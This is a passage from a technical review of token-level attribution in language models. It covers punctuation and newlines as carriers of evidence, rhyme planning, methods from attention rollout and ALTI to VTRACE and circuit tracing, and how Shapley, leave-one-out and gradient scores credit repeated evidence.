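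A low $C_i$ means that the earlier text is easy to recover from the token's states. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest losses, and nouns had among the highest. This fits the idea that tokens with little meaning of their own have more room for context. But the reconstruction model might extract information that the original model never uses, so a low score shows only that a token may carry evidence the original model uses.

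Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted tokens from the prompts of two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong-4k, which scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. The figures are percentages of correct answers. Stop words are common function words such as "the" and "and". In the last column, GPT-4o deleted only the stop words and punctuation that it judged could be removed without changing the meaning.

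| Model and benchmark | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 39.8 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 36.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BABILong | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 38.7 |
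| Mistral-7B, BABILong | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, BABILong | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BABILong | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 30.8 |

Deleting all punctuation lowered scores by about one point on MMLU and three to five on BABILong. Deleting articles usually lowered scores less, and Llama-3-8B did no worse on BABILong without them. The larger drop on long prompts is consistent with punctuation carrying evidence over a distance.

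We would also expect this if 4,000 tokens without a full stop are hard to read. Deleting a comma removes its state, but also removes a grammatical signal and makes the prompt unlike the training data. GPT-4o's deletions add to the doubt. On BABILong, they hurt Mistral and Qwen more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark did (31.4% and 32.2%), even though GPT-4o was told to remove only what was safe. Patching would avoid the ambiguity because it changes only the comma's state and leaves the text grammatical.

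Adding separators, by contrast, tends to raise accuracy. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) put an artificial marker after every sentence in the worked examples and the question. Scores rose in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On DROP, a reading test, Qwen2-7B improved from 38.1% to 50.6% and the far larger DeepSeek-V3 from 75.1% to 79.1%. Markers at random positions helped less than markers at sentence ends, and the markers drew much more attention than ordinary punctuation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that causal tests are still needed. The extra positions could store summaries of sentences or lead the model to work in smaller steps.

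### A newline that holds a rhyme

A formatting token can also hold something the model has worked out but not yet written. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

An attribution graph links learned features (units that often match a recognisable concept) by their influence on one another. In a graph tracing the word "rabbit" back through the model, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the two rhyming lines, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the rhyming sound, which drew on the word "it", had activated them. The rhyming evidence went from "it" to the newline, and from there to the end of the next line.

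To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from another poem. They did this at each token in turn, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. Suppressing the features elsewhere could not have had an effect, because they were active only at the newline, so the failure of "green" at the other positions is more informative. In 25 other poems, adding a planned word at the newline made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

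An attribution map that highlights only the newline would omit "grab it", the source of the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed some plans or the model does not always plan.

### Larger and newer models

Researchers have since looked for the same newline plan in open models, and most don't use one. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average state for lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average state for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the state at one token. Doing this at the last word of the first line consistently changed the rhyme. That word is a source token, so we don't need a carrier to explain the result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also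 changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by altering rhyme features at the end of the first line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the last word with the newline in 14 models. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline's state, and did so better in larger models. In Gemma 3, the newline probe's advantage over a probe at the next token grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The newline probe also had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. This evidence alone would suggest that the newline carries information about the rhyme in all three families.

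Patching produced a different result. Ma and Rui replaced the states at one position, across all layers, with states from a line that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information stored at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word's influence dropped sharply around layer 30, just as the newline's rose. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copied most of this information from the last word to the newline. Replacing only what these heads copied changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing the newline's entire state at the layer where that worked best. Doing the same with five random heads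 had no effect. Gemma splits the line ending into a comma and a newline, and patching the comma had almost no effect.

A 27-billion-parameter model used its newline and a 70-billion-parameter one did not, so size isn't the only thing that matters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no influence of the newline on the rhyme in 8,640 lines written by small open models. The newline strongly affected the next word, but the effect had vanished six words later. The paper notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger, so the small models' results cannot rule out that larger models plan at the newline.

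These negative results for rhymes don't contradict the sentiment results. A rhyme depends on one word right beside the newline, so a head can easily read that word directly. The sentiment of a clause may be spread over several words, and a summary lets later heads read it without attending to each of them. The methods also differ, since Tigges and colleagues froze attention while the rhyme experiments let it change. In the rhyme experiments, a model with a patched newline could therefore shift its attention back to the rhyming word.

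For sentiment, the evidence from frozen patching covers models only up to Pythia-2.8b, and the trend with distance was measured only up to 22 inserted tokens. Tigges and colleagues expect the motif to matter more as context windows grow, but they tested nothing close to a prompt of many thousands of tokens. The largest models in the rhyme experiments came out in 2024 and 2025. Anyone working with a newer model should therefore run the test on that model and on their own task. The test can work with little data. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts and generated 20 lines per pair at each layer and position.

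## Tracing evidence back through the tokens that carried it

An engineer who has shown that a comma carries evidence still has to find the words that the evidence came from. Multi-hop attribution does this by working backwards, from the output to the comma and from the comma to the tokens it attended to in earlier layers. Here is a constructed example with three direct influences:

| From | To | Direct influence |
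|---|---|---|
| "hates" | answer | 0.1 |
| "hates" | comma | 0.8 |
| comma | answer | 0.6 |

Direct scoring gives the comma 0.6 and "hates" 0.1. But 80% of what the comma passes on came from "hates", so "hates" also contributed 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through the comma. Adding its direct influence gives "hates" a total of 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.58. The remaining 0.12 of the comma's influence came from other words or from the comma itself.

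The answer depended on the state at the comma by 0.6 and on the word "hates" by 0.58, and both scores are correct. But adding them double-counts the 0.48 that travelled from "hates" through the comma, giving 1.18 when the total influence on the answer is only 0.7. A heatmap whose scores are supposed to add up to that total can show 0.1 for "hates" and 0.6 for the comma, or 0.58 and 0.12, but not the higher score for each.

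Some methods get 0.58 without any tracing. By the chain rule, the gradient of the answer with respect to the input embedding of "hates" is the direct effect plus the product along the path through the comma. Deleting "hates" from the prompt also removes both effects. But if the gradient is taken at a later layer, after "hates" has passed its content to the comma, it gives the comma 0.6 and "hates" 0.1, just as direct scoring does. Methods that read attention weights or internal states always start from direct influences, so they need a rule for combining them.

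### Attention rollout and the token that never gives credit back

Attention rollout was one of the first such rules. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write it as a product of matrices, one per layer:

$$R = \hat A^{L} \cdots \hat A^{2}\hat A^{1}, \qquad \hat A^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{l} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

$A^l$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which passes each state on unchanged. Because $R$ is a matrix product, each entry is the sum, over every route from an input token to a final position, of the product of the weights along that route.

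In a model with a causal mask, an attention sink ruins this sum. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If, in all 32 layers, every position gave the first token 71% of its attention, the average for Llama-3.1-8B, each layer would move 35.5% of the remaining credit to that token. The rest of the prompt would keep $0.645^{32}$ of the credit, less than one millionth. Real layers vary, but rollout compounds the sink's share across layers, whereas a plain average of the attention weights counts it only once.

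Rollout's even split between attention and the residual stream adds a further error. Even with the right balance, its product is only as accurate as the matrices it multiplies. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) tested single layers of BERT on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb masked. Only "pictures" shows that the verb must be plural. Raw attention from the masked position picked out such words worse than random scores did. Their measure, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps all queries and keys the same, and records how much the layer's output changes. In these tests, it gave the decisive word more credit than the other single-layer measures did.

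### Better shares for each layer

ALTI, the method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà propose, keeps the matrix product but replaces the attention weights. It splits the output $y_i$ of an attention block into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each token $j$, with the residual stream and the normalisation step included. A token gets more credit the closer its vector is to the whole:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

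GlobEnc, a method from the same year, instead uses the length of each token's vector, extending norm-based attention across layers. Ferrando and colleagues compared these methods on BERT by removing up to half of the tokens, highest scores first, and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability, where a larger drop is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 |
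| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 |

The sink problem from Llama doesn't fully explain Rollout's poor result, because BERT has no causal mask and its separator can pass credit on to other tokens. The gap between GlobEnc and ALTI is probably due to direction, which vector length ignores. When Ferrando and colleagues compared vector length with distance to the output and kept everything else the same, length scored 0.134 on SST-2 and distance scored 0.300.

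ALTI stops at the last layer's state and ignores the classifier on top. It therefore gives the same explanation for "positive" as for "negative".

### Why a share is not enough

Suppose the comma's state is the sum of two vectors, (4, 0) from "film" and (0, 1) from "hates". By length, "film" supplied 80% of it. Suppose also that the head that produces the answer reads only the second coordinate. Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all reduce the comma's contents to shares before tracing further back, so they would pass most of the comma's credit to "film", which contributed nothing to the answer. The error comes mainly from discarding the vectors, not from how the shares are measured.

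Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep them. At every layer they write the state at position $i$ as a sum with one vector for each input token $k$:

$$x_i^{l} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l}$$

Each part then goes through the next layer separately. In the example, the head's value matrix would remove the part from "film" and keep the part from "hates", so "hates" would get all the credit.

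Attention is easy to split into each token's contribution once the weights are known, because the rest of the computation is linear. The MLP is harder. DecompX replaces its activation function with a straight line through the origin and the actual operating point. If an input of 2 gives an output of 1.9, DecompX multiplies each token's part of that input by 0.95, so the parts still add up to the true output. Applying the same method to the classifier gives each word a positive or negative score for each class.

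On SST-2, masking the words that DecompX ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.627, compared with 0.416 for ALTI, 0.340 for integrated gradients and 0.307 for GlobEnc. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the top 10% of tokens, accuracy fell by just 2.64 points from 92.89%. DecompX beat ALTI partly because the test measures the predicted class and DecompX, unlike ALTI, explains a particular class. Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the MLPs did. But a version without the classifier, MLPs or biases still beat GlobEnc, so carrying vectors helps even without those components.

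When Modarressi and colleagues left the model's bias terms out of DecompX, separators received disproportionate scores. Including the biases corrected this, but their deletion test can't confirm the correction because it never masks special tokens.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this method must store up to a million vectors per layer, and the experiments cover only BERT and RoBERTa. Relevance propagation avoids this storage by working backwards from one output score. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLRP, a 2024 method by Achtibat and colleagues, as adding rules for the softmax and for the multiplication of weights and values, so that the total relevance stays constant through an attention layer. Credit that reaches the comma therefore continues to "hates" in the same backward pass. AttnLRP needs one such pass for every output token it explains, so explaining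 a long response takes a lot of computation. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 87 GB of memory.

### When the carrier is something the model wrote

A model that reasons in writing generates some of the tokens that carry evidence. Suppose a prompt gives a ticket price of 40 dollars. The model writes "two tickets cost 80", continues for a page, and answers "80". By then it may be copying the 80 it wrote earlier, in which case the 40 in the prompt has little effect on the last step.

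Even a gradient at the input embeddings misses this route, because it measures how a small change to "40" would affect the answer with the written "80" still in place. Deleting "40" and rescoring the same response has the same limitation. To trace the evidence back to the prompt, the engineer has to explain separately why the model wrote "80".

FlashTrace, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues, traces evidence back step by step. It attributes the answer, then attributes the highest-scoring tokens the model wrote, and combines the results. It takes a limited number of steps, which works well when a few strong links connect the answer to the prompt.

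Tracing works less well when evidence travels along many weak paths. Suppose "never" reaches the answer through ten reasoning steps, with each path worth 0.05 for a total of 0.5, while "film" reaches it through a single path worth 0.2. A method that follows only the strongest path from each word gives "never" 0.05 and scores "film" four times higher. Following the three strongest paths raises "never" to 0.15, which is still below the 0.2 for "film".

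### VTRACE and the sum over all paths

Yuan and colleagues found a case like this in a vision-language model. The model's answer depended on an officer's cap, and the evidence passed through written words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the image patch showing the cap 164th of 176. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

Their method, VTRACE (September 2026), first builds a matrix $W$ of direct influences between all pairs of tokens, in the prompt and in the response. The influence of token $i$ on a later token $j$ is

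$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\Big[\sum_h a_{ji}\,\big\langle \tilde f(x_i),\, \Delta_j\big\rangle\Big]_+}{\|\Delta_j\|}$$

Here $a_{ji}$ is the attention from $j$ to $i$ in head $h$, and $\Delta_j$ is everything that the attention layer adds at $j$. The vector $\tilde f(x_i)$ is the value vector of $i$ after the output projection, minus the average for tokens of the same kind (image or text). The brackets with a plus sign turn negative totals into zero. Apart from the subtraction, this closely resembles the contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone. The subtraction removes whatever all image patches add in common, but it also turns an image sink with a value vector close to zero into roughly minus the average. The sink's score then depends on whether $\Delta_j$ points away from the average patch.

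VTRACE then divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat W$ and adds up the paths of every length, with a factor $\gamma$ that can discount long ones:

$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \gamma^3 \hat W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $\hat W^2$ cover all paths with one token in between, those of $\hat W^3$ all paths with two, and so on. Influence only runs forward, so a text of $T$ tokens has no path longer than $T-1$ steps, and all higher powers of $\hat W$ are zero. A single matrix inversion therefore gives the exact sum of the series. By default $\gamma$ is 1, which means no discount.

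For "hates", the comma and the answer, in that order, and without the division, the calculation is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-W)^{-1} - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.58 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry is the 0.58 from before.

Dividing by the largest entry changes the relative strength of paths. If the largest entry is 0.8, the direct influence of "hates" becomes 0.125 and the influence through the comma becomes 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The influence through the comma was 4.8 times the direct influence before the division and is 6 times afterward. The scores are therefore good for ranking tokens, but they are not percentages of the evidence.

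The final score for a token $r$ is $(1 + \text{In}_r) \times \text{Out}_r$, where $\text{Out}_r$ is its total influence on the output and $\text{In}_r$ is the total influence it received from earlier tokens. This score counts the paths that pass through a token as well as those that start there. In the example, "hates" gets 0.875 and the comma gets (1 + 1) × 0.75 = 1.5, so the comma ranks first again. That may be reasonable for predicting the effect of deleting a token, since deletion cuts every path through it. The entries of $R$ are better for finding where the evidence came from, although the entries for "hates" and the comma still overlap.

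Averaging over layers causes another problem. Suppose the answer position reads the comma in layer 1, and the comma reads "hates" only in layer 2. Nothing from "hates" can have reached the answer through the comma, but the path sum still counts this route because $W$ doesn't preserve the order of the layers. Rollout and ALTI avoid this error by multiplying the layers in order. The problem matters less for text that the model wrote, because each written token is fed back in at the bottom of the network. For a comma in the prompt, VTRACE can credit evidence that never reached the answer through that comma.

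### What the path sum adds in practice

Summing over indirect paths as well as direct influences moves credit to much earlier tokens. With direct influences alone, 58% of the credit for a generated token fell on the 20 tokens just before it, but when all paths were included, 75% fell on tokens further back. The image's share of the credit for the answer rose from 0.7% with direct influences to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths.

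To check whether the extra credit was deserved, Yuan and colleagues removed prompt tokens in order of their scores and measured how fast the likelihood of the original response fell (deletion). They also did the reverse, restoring tokens to a fully masked prompt (insertion). Over six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat the best of seven other methods by 7.1% on insertion and 18.0% on deletion when ranking image and text together, and by 6.8% and 9.3% when ranking only image patches. They then switched off VTRACE's parts one at a time. In the table, higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

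| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the average | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without the path sum | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rebalancing image and text | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Most of the improvement clearly comes from the path sum. It also improved IFR, an older method that otherwise counts only direct influence, although IFR did best with $\gamma$ around 0.5.

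The rebalancing in the last row is a separate step. VTRACE masks the whole image, the whole text and then both, and scales the image scores so that the two totals match the measured effects. This scaling never changes the ranking of patches within the image.

Attention rollout did better here than its treatment of sinks would suggest, and on two of the six benchmarks it was the best of the older methods at restoring image patches. Even when a sink receives nearly all the credit, the ranking of the other tokens can still be useful.

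Deletion metrics can mislead in general, and this test also has gaps that matter for formatting tokens. It never removes chat-template tokens, so it can't show whether their scores are right. It also measures the likelihood of the whole response, so an image patch can do well because it helped the model write an early description, even if the path from that description to the final answer is wrong.

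*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the pairwise influences instead. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues remove each prompt sentence and reasoning step in turn, record how the log-probability of every later step changes, and fit a linear model. This takes about one forward pass per sentence or step. On GSM8K problems with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the measured influences scored 231 on a deletion test, while a version that altered attention weights and used less compute scored 107. That version changed only one layer and approximated the rest of the network, so its score doesn't show that attention-based influences can't work. Wei and colleagues also keep all the other written steps fixed, so a single entry in their matrix leaves out any effect the removal would have had by changing the steps in between.

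### Agent conversations

The distances are even longer for an agent, a model that calls tools and talks to a user over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline agent tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to turn 27, a tool result that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim rests on turn 24, where the agent worked out that the customer was eligible. It did so by combining the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 with an insurance field that a tool had returned in turn 9. The agent could look up the booking only because the customer had given a user ID in turn 3.

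Tokengeist, published in July 2026, applies an existing attribution method over and over, with whole turns as the units:

1. Score every sentence before the claim, and give each turn the score of its best sentence. Working with sentences reduces the noise from attention spikes on punctuation.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
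4. If it is a tool result, go to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
5. If the agent wrote it, explain that turn in the same way, up to a depth of eight.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal tested this on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. Source recall is the percentage of original sources that a method finds. Edge F1 also checks the links between turns and penalises wrong ones. These are the results on TauBench, a set of airline and retail conversations, before and after adding recursion:

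| Scoring method | Source recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention, Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6 → 89.1 | 20.3 → 52.5 |
| AT2, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0 → 88.0 | 17.0 → 40.3 |
| Averaged attention, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 55.0 |
| AT2, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 → 89.3 | 19.1 → 62.8 |
| Text similarity, no model internals | 39.8 → 76.5 | 10.3 → 14.7 |

Across four models, recursion raised the average source recall of the two attention-based scorers from 18% to 87%. Following the fixed link from a tool result to its call, without recursion, added at most 4 points, so recursion itself finds the sources. The text-similarity row shows that it can do this without a good scorer, but identifying the intermediate steps correctly requires one.

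Recall alone can be misleading, because a method that returns more turns will find more sources. The Edge F1 scores show that even the best version gets many links wrong. Tokengeist also keeps only a few strong links at each step, so a claim that draws a little on each of ten turns would pose the same problem as the ten weak paths.

Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked only a small sample. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, while other models supplied the attention weights. Tang and colleagues repeated the test on conversations that the scoring model had written. With averaged attention, source recall rose from 31.3% to 89.3% for Llama and from 27.0% to 90.8% for Qwen, so the improvement doesn't depend on using different models for writing and scoring. But the reference answers still describe where the information in a claim appears in the conversation,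 so the test wouldn't detect whether a model could have got the same fact from somewhere else.

### Attribution graphs and the reason a carrier was read

The attribution graph that linked "rabbit" to a newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku traces evidence at a finer scale, from one learned feature to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how Anthropic builds these graphs. They train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with features of which only a few are active at a time. For the prompt under study, they add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from the original run. All direct effects between features are then linear. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

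$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and the residual stream. The influences on a feature sum exactly to its input, so no credit goes missing along the way. A typical graph is far too big to read. Pruning it to a tenth of its nodes costs about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one of their examples, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and almost nothing from "National". They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. ALTI, DecompX and VTRACE have the same limitation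 because they also take the attention weights as given.

Query-key tracing fills much of this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's score, before the softmax, is a product of two states. If each state is a sum of feature vectors $u_f$ with activations $a_f$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

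$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_{i,f}\,a_{j,g}\,\big(u_f W_Q\big)\cdot\big(u_g W_K\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The largest terms show which feature at the reading position matched which feature at the carrier. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, so you can look up the right head.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to "Yes" or "No" drew heavily on generic features at the word "banana", so an attribution graph that holds attention fixed would look similar for opposite answers. The difference was in which attention heads attended to "banana". One group did so when the color matched, and another did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in those heads' query inputs flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

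Query-key tracing explains a token's attention score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose a comma scores 2 and the only other token, BOS, scores 5. The comma gets about 5% of the attention. If the score of BOS drops to 1, the comma gets 73%, even though the explanation of its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the competing tokens that mattered. Sinks make this a practical problem, because a head often reads a carrier only when something stops it from attending to BOS.

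*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". It matches the two by sound, pairing a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature at the newline for having followed an "ee" sound. But the head copies from that position only the information that a newline comes next. Tracing that information with attention held fixed would lead to the newline and stop there, even though the head would not have found that newline without the word "dream".

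Luger and colleagues also traced evidence through an unlikely token. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". Query-key tracing showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a". They then looked for a head that had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity and the only earlier word connected with Zambia. They found one, and it wrote the same features that the later head read.

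Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Substituting each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The Zambia feature therefore explains why the head attends little to "a" when the country matches, but something else about Ivory Coast must have helped raise the attention to 0.87.

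## Crediting evidence that is repeated or spread over many tokens

A sentence can supply the evidence for an answer and still score zero in a leave-one-out deletion test if the prompt repeats that evidence elsewhere. Suppose a contract states a 30-day notice period in clause 4 and again in the summary. A model asked for the notice period will still answer "30 days" if only one of the sentences is deleted. Both sentences therefore score zero, although the model could not have answered without at least one of them.

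### One fact in k places

The error is easy to calculate for an idealised model whose output $f$ is 1 if the prompt contains at least one of $k$ copies of a fact, and 0 otherwise. When $k \geq 2$, removing any one copy leaves the output unchanged, so every leave-one-out score is $1 - 1 = 0$.

Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, avoid this by also measuring the output on smaller prompts. The method adds the prompt's pieces to an empty prompt in every possible order and credits each piece with the average change in output when it is added. In each order, the first copy added changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each of the $k$ copies is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, and these values sum to the full output of 1.

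Another approach deletes each piece with probability one half, repeats this many times, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the pieces that remain. Without regularisation, and with enough samples, the coefficient of copy $i$ is the average output with that copy minus the average output without it:

$$\beta_i = 1 - \big(1 - 2^{-(k-1)}\big) = 2^{-(k-1)}$$

The first average is 1, because copy $i$ is enough by itself. Without copy $i$, the output is 0 only if the other $k-1$ copies are all missing too, which has probability $2^{-(k-1)}$.

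| Copies | Leave-one-out score | Half-deletion coefficient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |

With 20 copies, the coefficient is about two millionths. No realistic number of samples would reveal it, because deleting a random half of the input removes all 20 copies only about once in a million tries.

The three scores differ only in how much of the prompt they keep. A copy matters only when the other $k-1$ copies are all absent. If each other piece of the prompt stays with probability $\alpha$, this happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$. Leave-one-out sets $\alpha$ to 1, and random half-deletion sets it to 0.5. The Shapley value averages over all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, which gives $1/k$.

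Gradients have the same problem. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of two copies, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A smooth version of the idealised model is

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 - x_2$$

At the full input both strengths are 1, so both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients starts from the baseline where both are 0 and averages along the line to the full input:

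$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The second copy also gets 1/2. A real network won't follow this formula exactly, and shrinking an embedding isn't the same as deleting a word, but the calculation shows why a method has to evaluate the network on more than the full prompt.

### Evidence that works only in combination

When the model needs several facts together, leave-one-out makes the opposite error and gives them too much total credit. Suppose a prompt contains "The door code is the year Anna was born" and "Anna was born in 1985". Removing either sentence ruins the answer, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, but removing both sentences lowers the output by only 1.

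When the model needs both sentences, Shapley values and random half-deletion both give each sentence a score of 1/2. In general, if the model needs all of $k$ parts, each part has a Shapley value of $1/k$ and a half-deletion coefficient of $2^{-(k-1)}$, the same scores it would get if the parts were copies. So you can't tell from two scores of 1/2 whether the answer depends on one fact stated twice or on two different facts.

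Leave-one-out can distinguish redundancy from interdependence if the engineer also deletes the whole group. The group contains redundancy if the individual scores add up to less than the drop from deleting the group, and its members depend on one another if the scores add up to more. The two effects can cancel in a mixed group, so equal totals don't rule out either.

Evidence can also be spread thin without any repetition. Suppose a film review has fifty mildly positive words, and each adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the label "positive" (the logarithm of the label's probability divided by the alternative's). The log-odds then total 5, which gives the label a probability of 99.3%. Deleting one word lowers that probability by 0.07 percentage points, while deleting all fifty lowers it by 49 points. The fifty leave-one-out scores add up to only 7% of that drop. Measured in log-odds, each word scores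 0.1 and the scores add up to the full 5. Using log-odds doesn't help with exact copies, because removing one copy leaves the log-odds unchanged too.

### How often documents repeat their evidence

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in long documents with charts and tables. In one survey report, the finding that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark's answer key marks only the chart on page 7 as evidence.

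Of 154 test questions, 19.5% needed a fact that the document also stated outside the marked evidence. Claude did the annotation, but a check by two human reviewers suggested the true figure may be nearer 30%. Repeated facts were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions needed one.

The experimenters then gave four models six pages that included both the marked evidence and a copy. They covered either one or all of the places that stated the fact. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct. The last column shows facts for which the experimenters had found no copy.

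| Model | Marked place covered | All known places covered | No copy, marked place covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76 | 20 | 11 |

For 41% to 56% of the repeated facts, the answer survived when only the marked place was covered but failed when every place stating the fact was covered. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, and some answers probably survived because the value was still visible in a logo or picture. Still, the effect is large in all four models, and covering random lines of the same area changed far fewer answers.

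Yuan, Yao and colleagues point out that neither test identifies which copy the model read. If pages 7 and 34 both give the figure, removing either page will leave the answer unchanged, whichever one the model used. An experimenter could find out which copy it used by freezing the attention weights and patching one copy with states from a document that gives a different figure.

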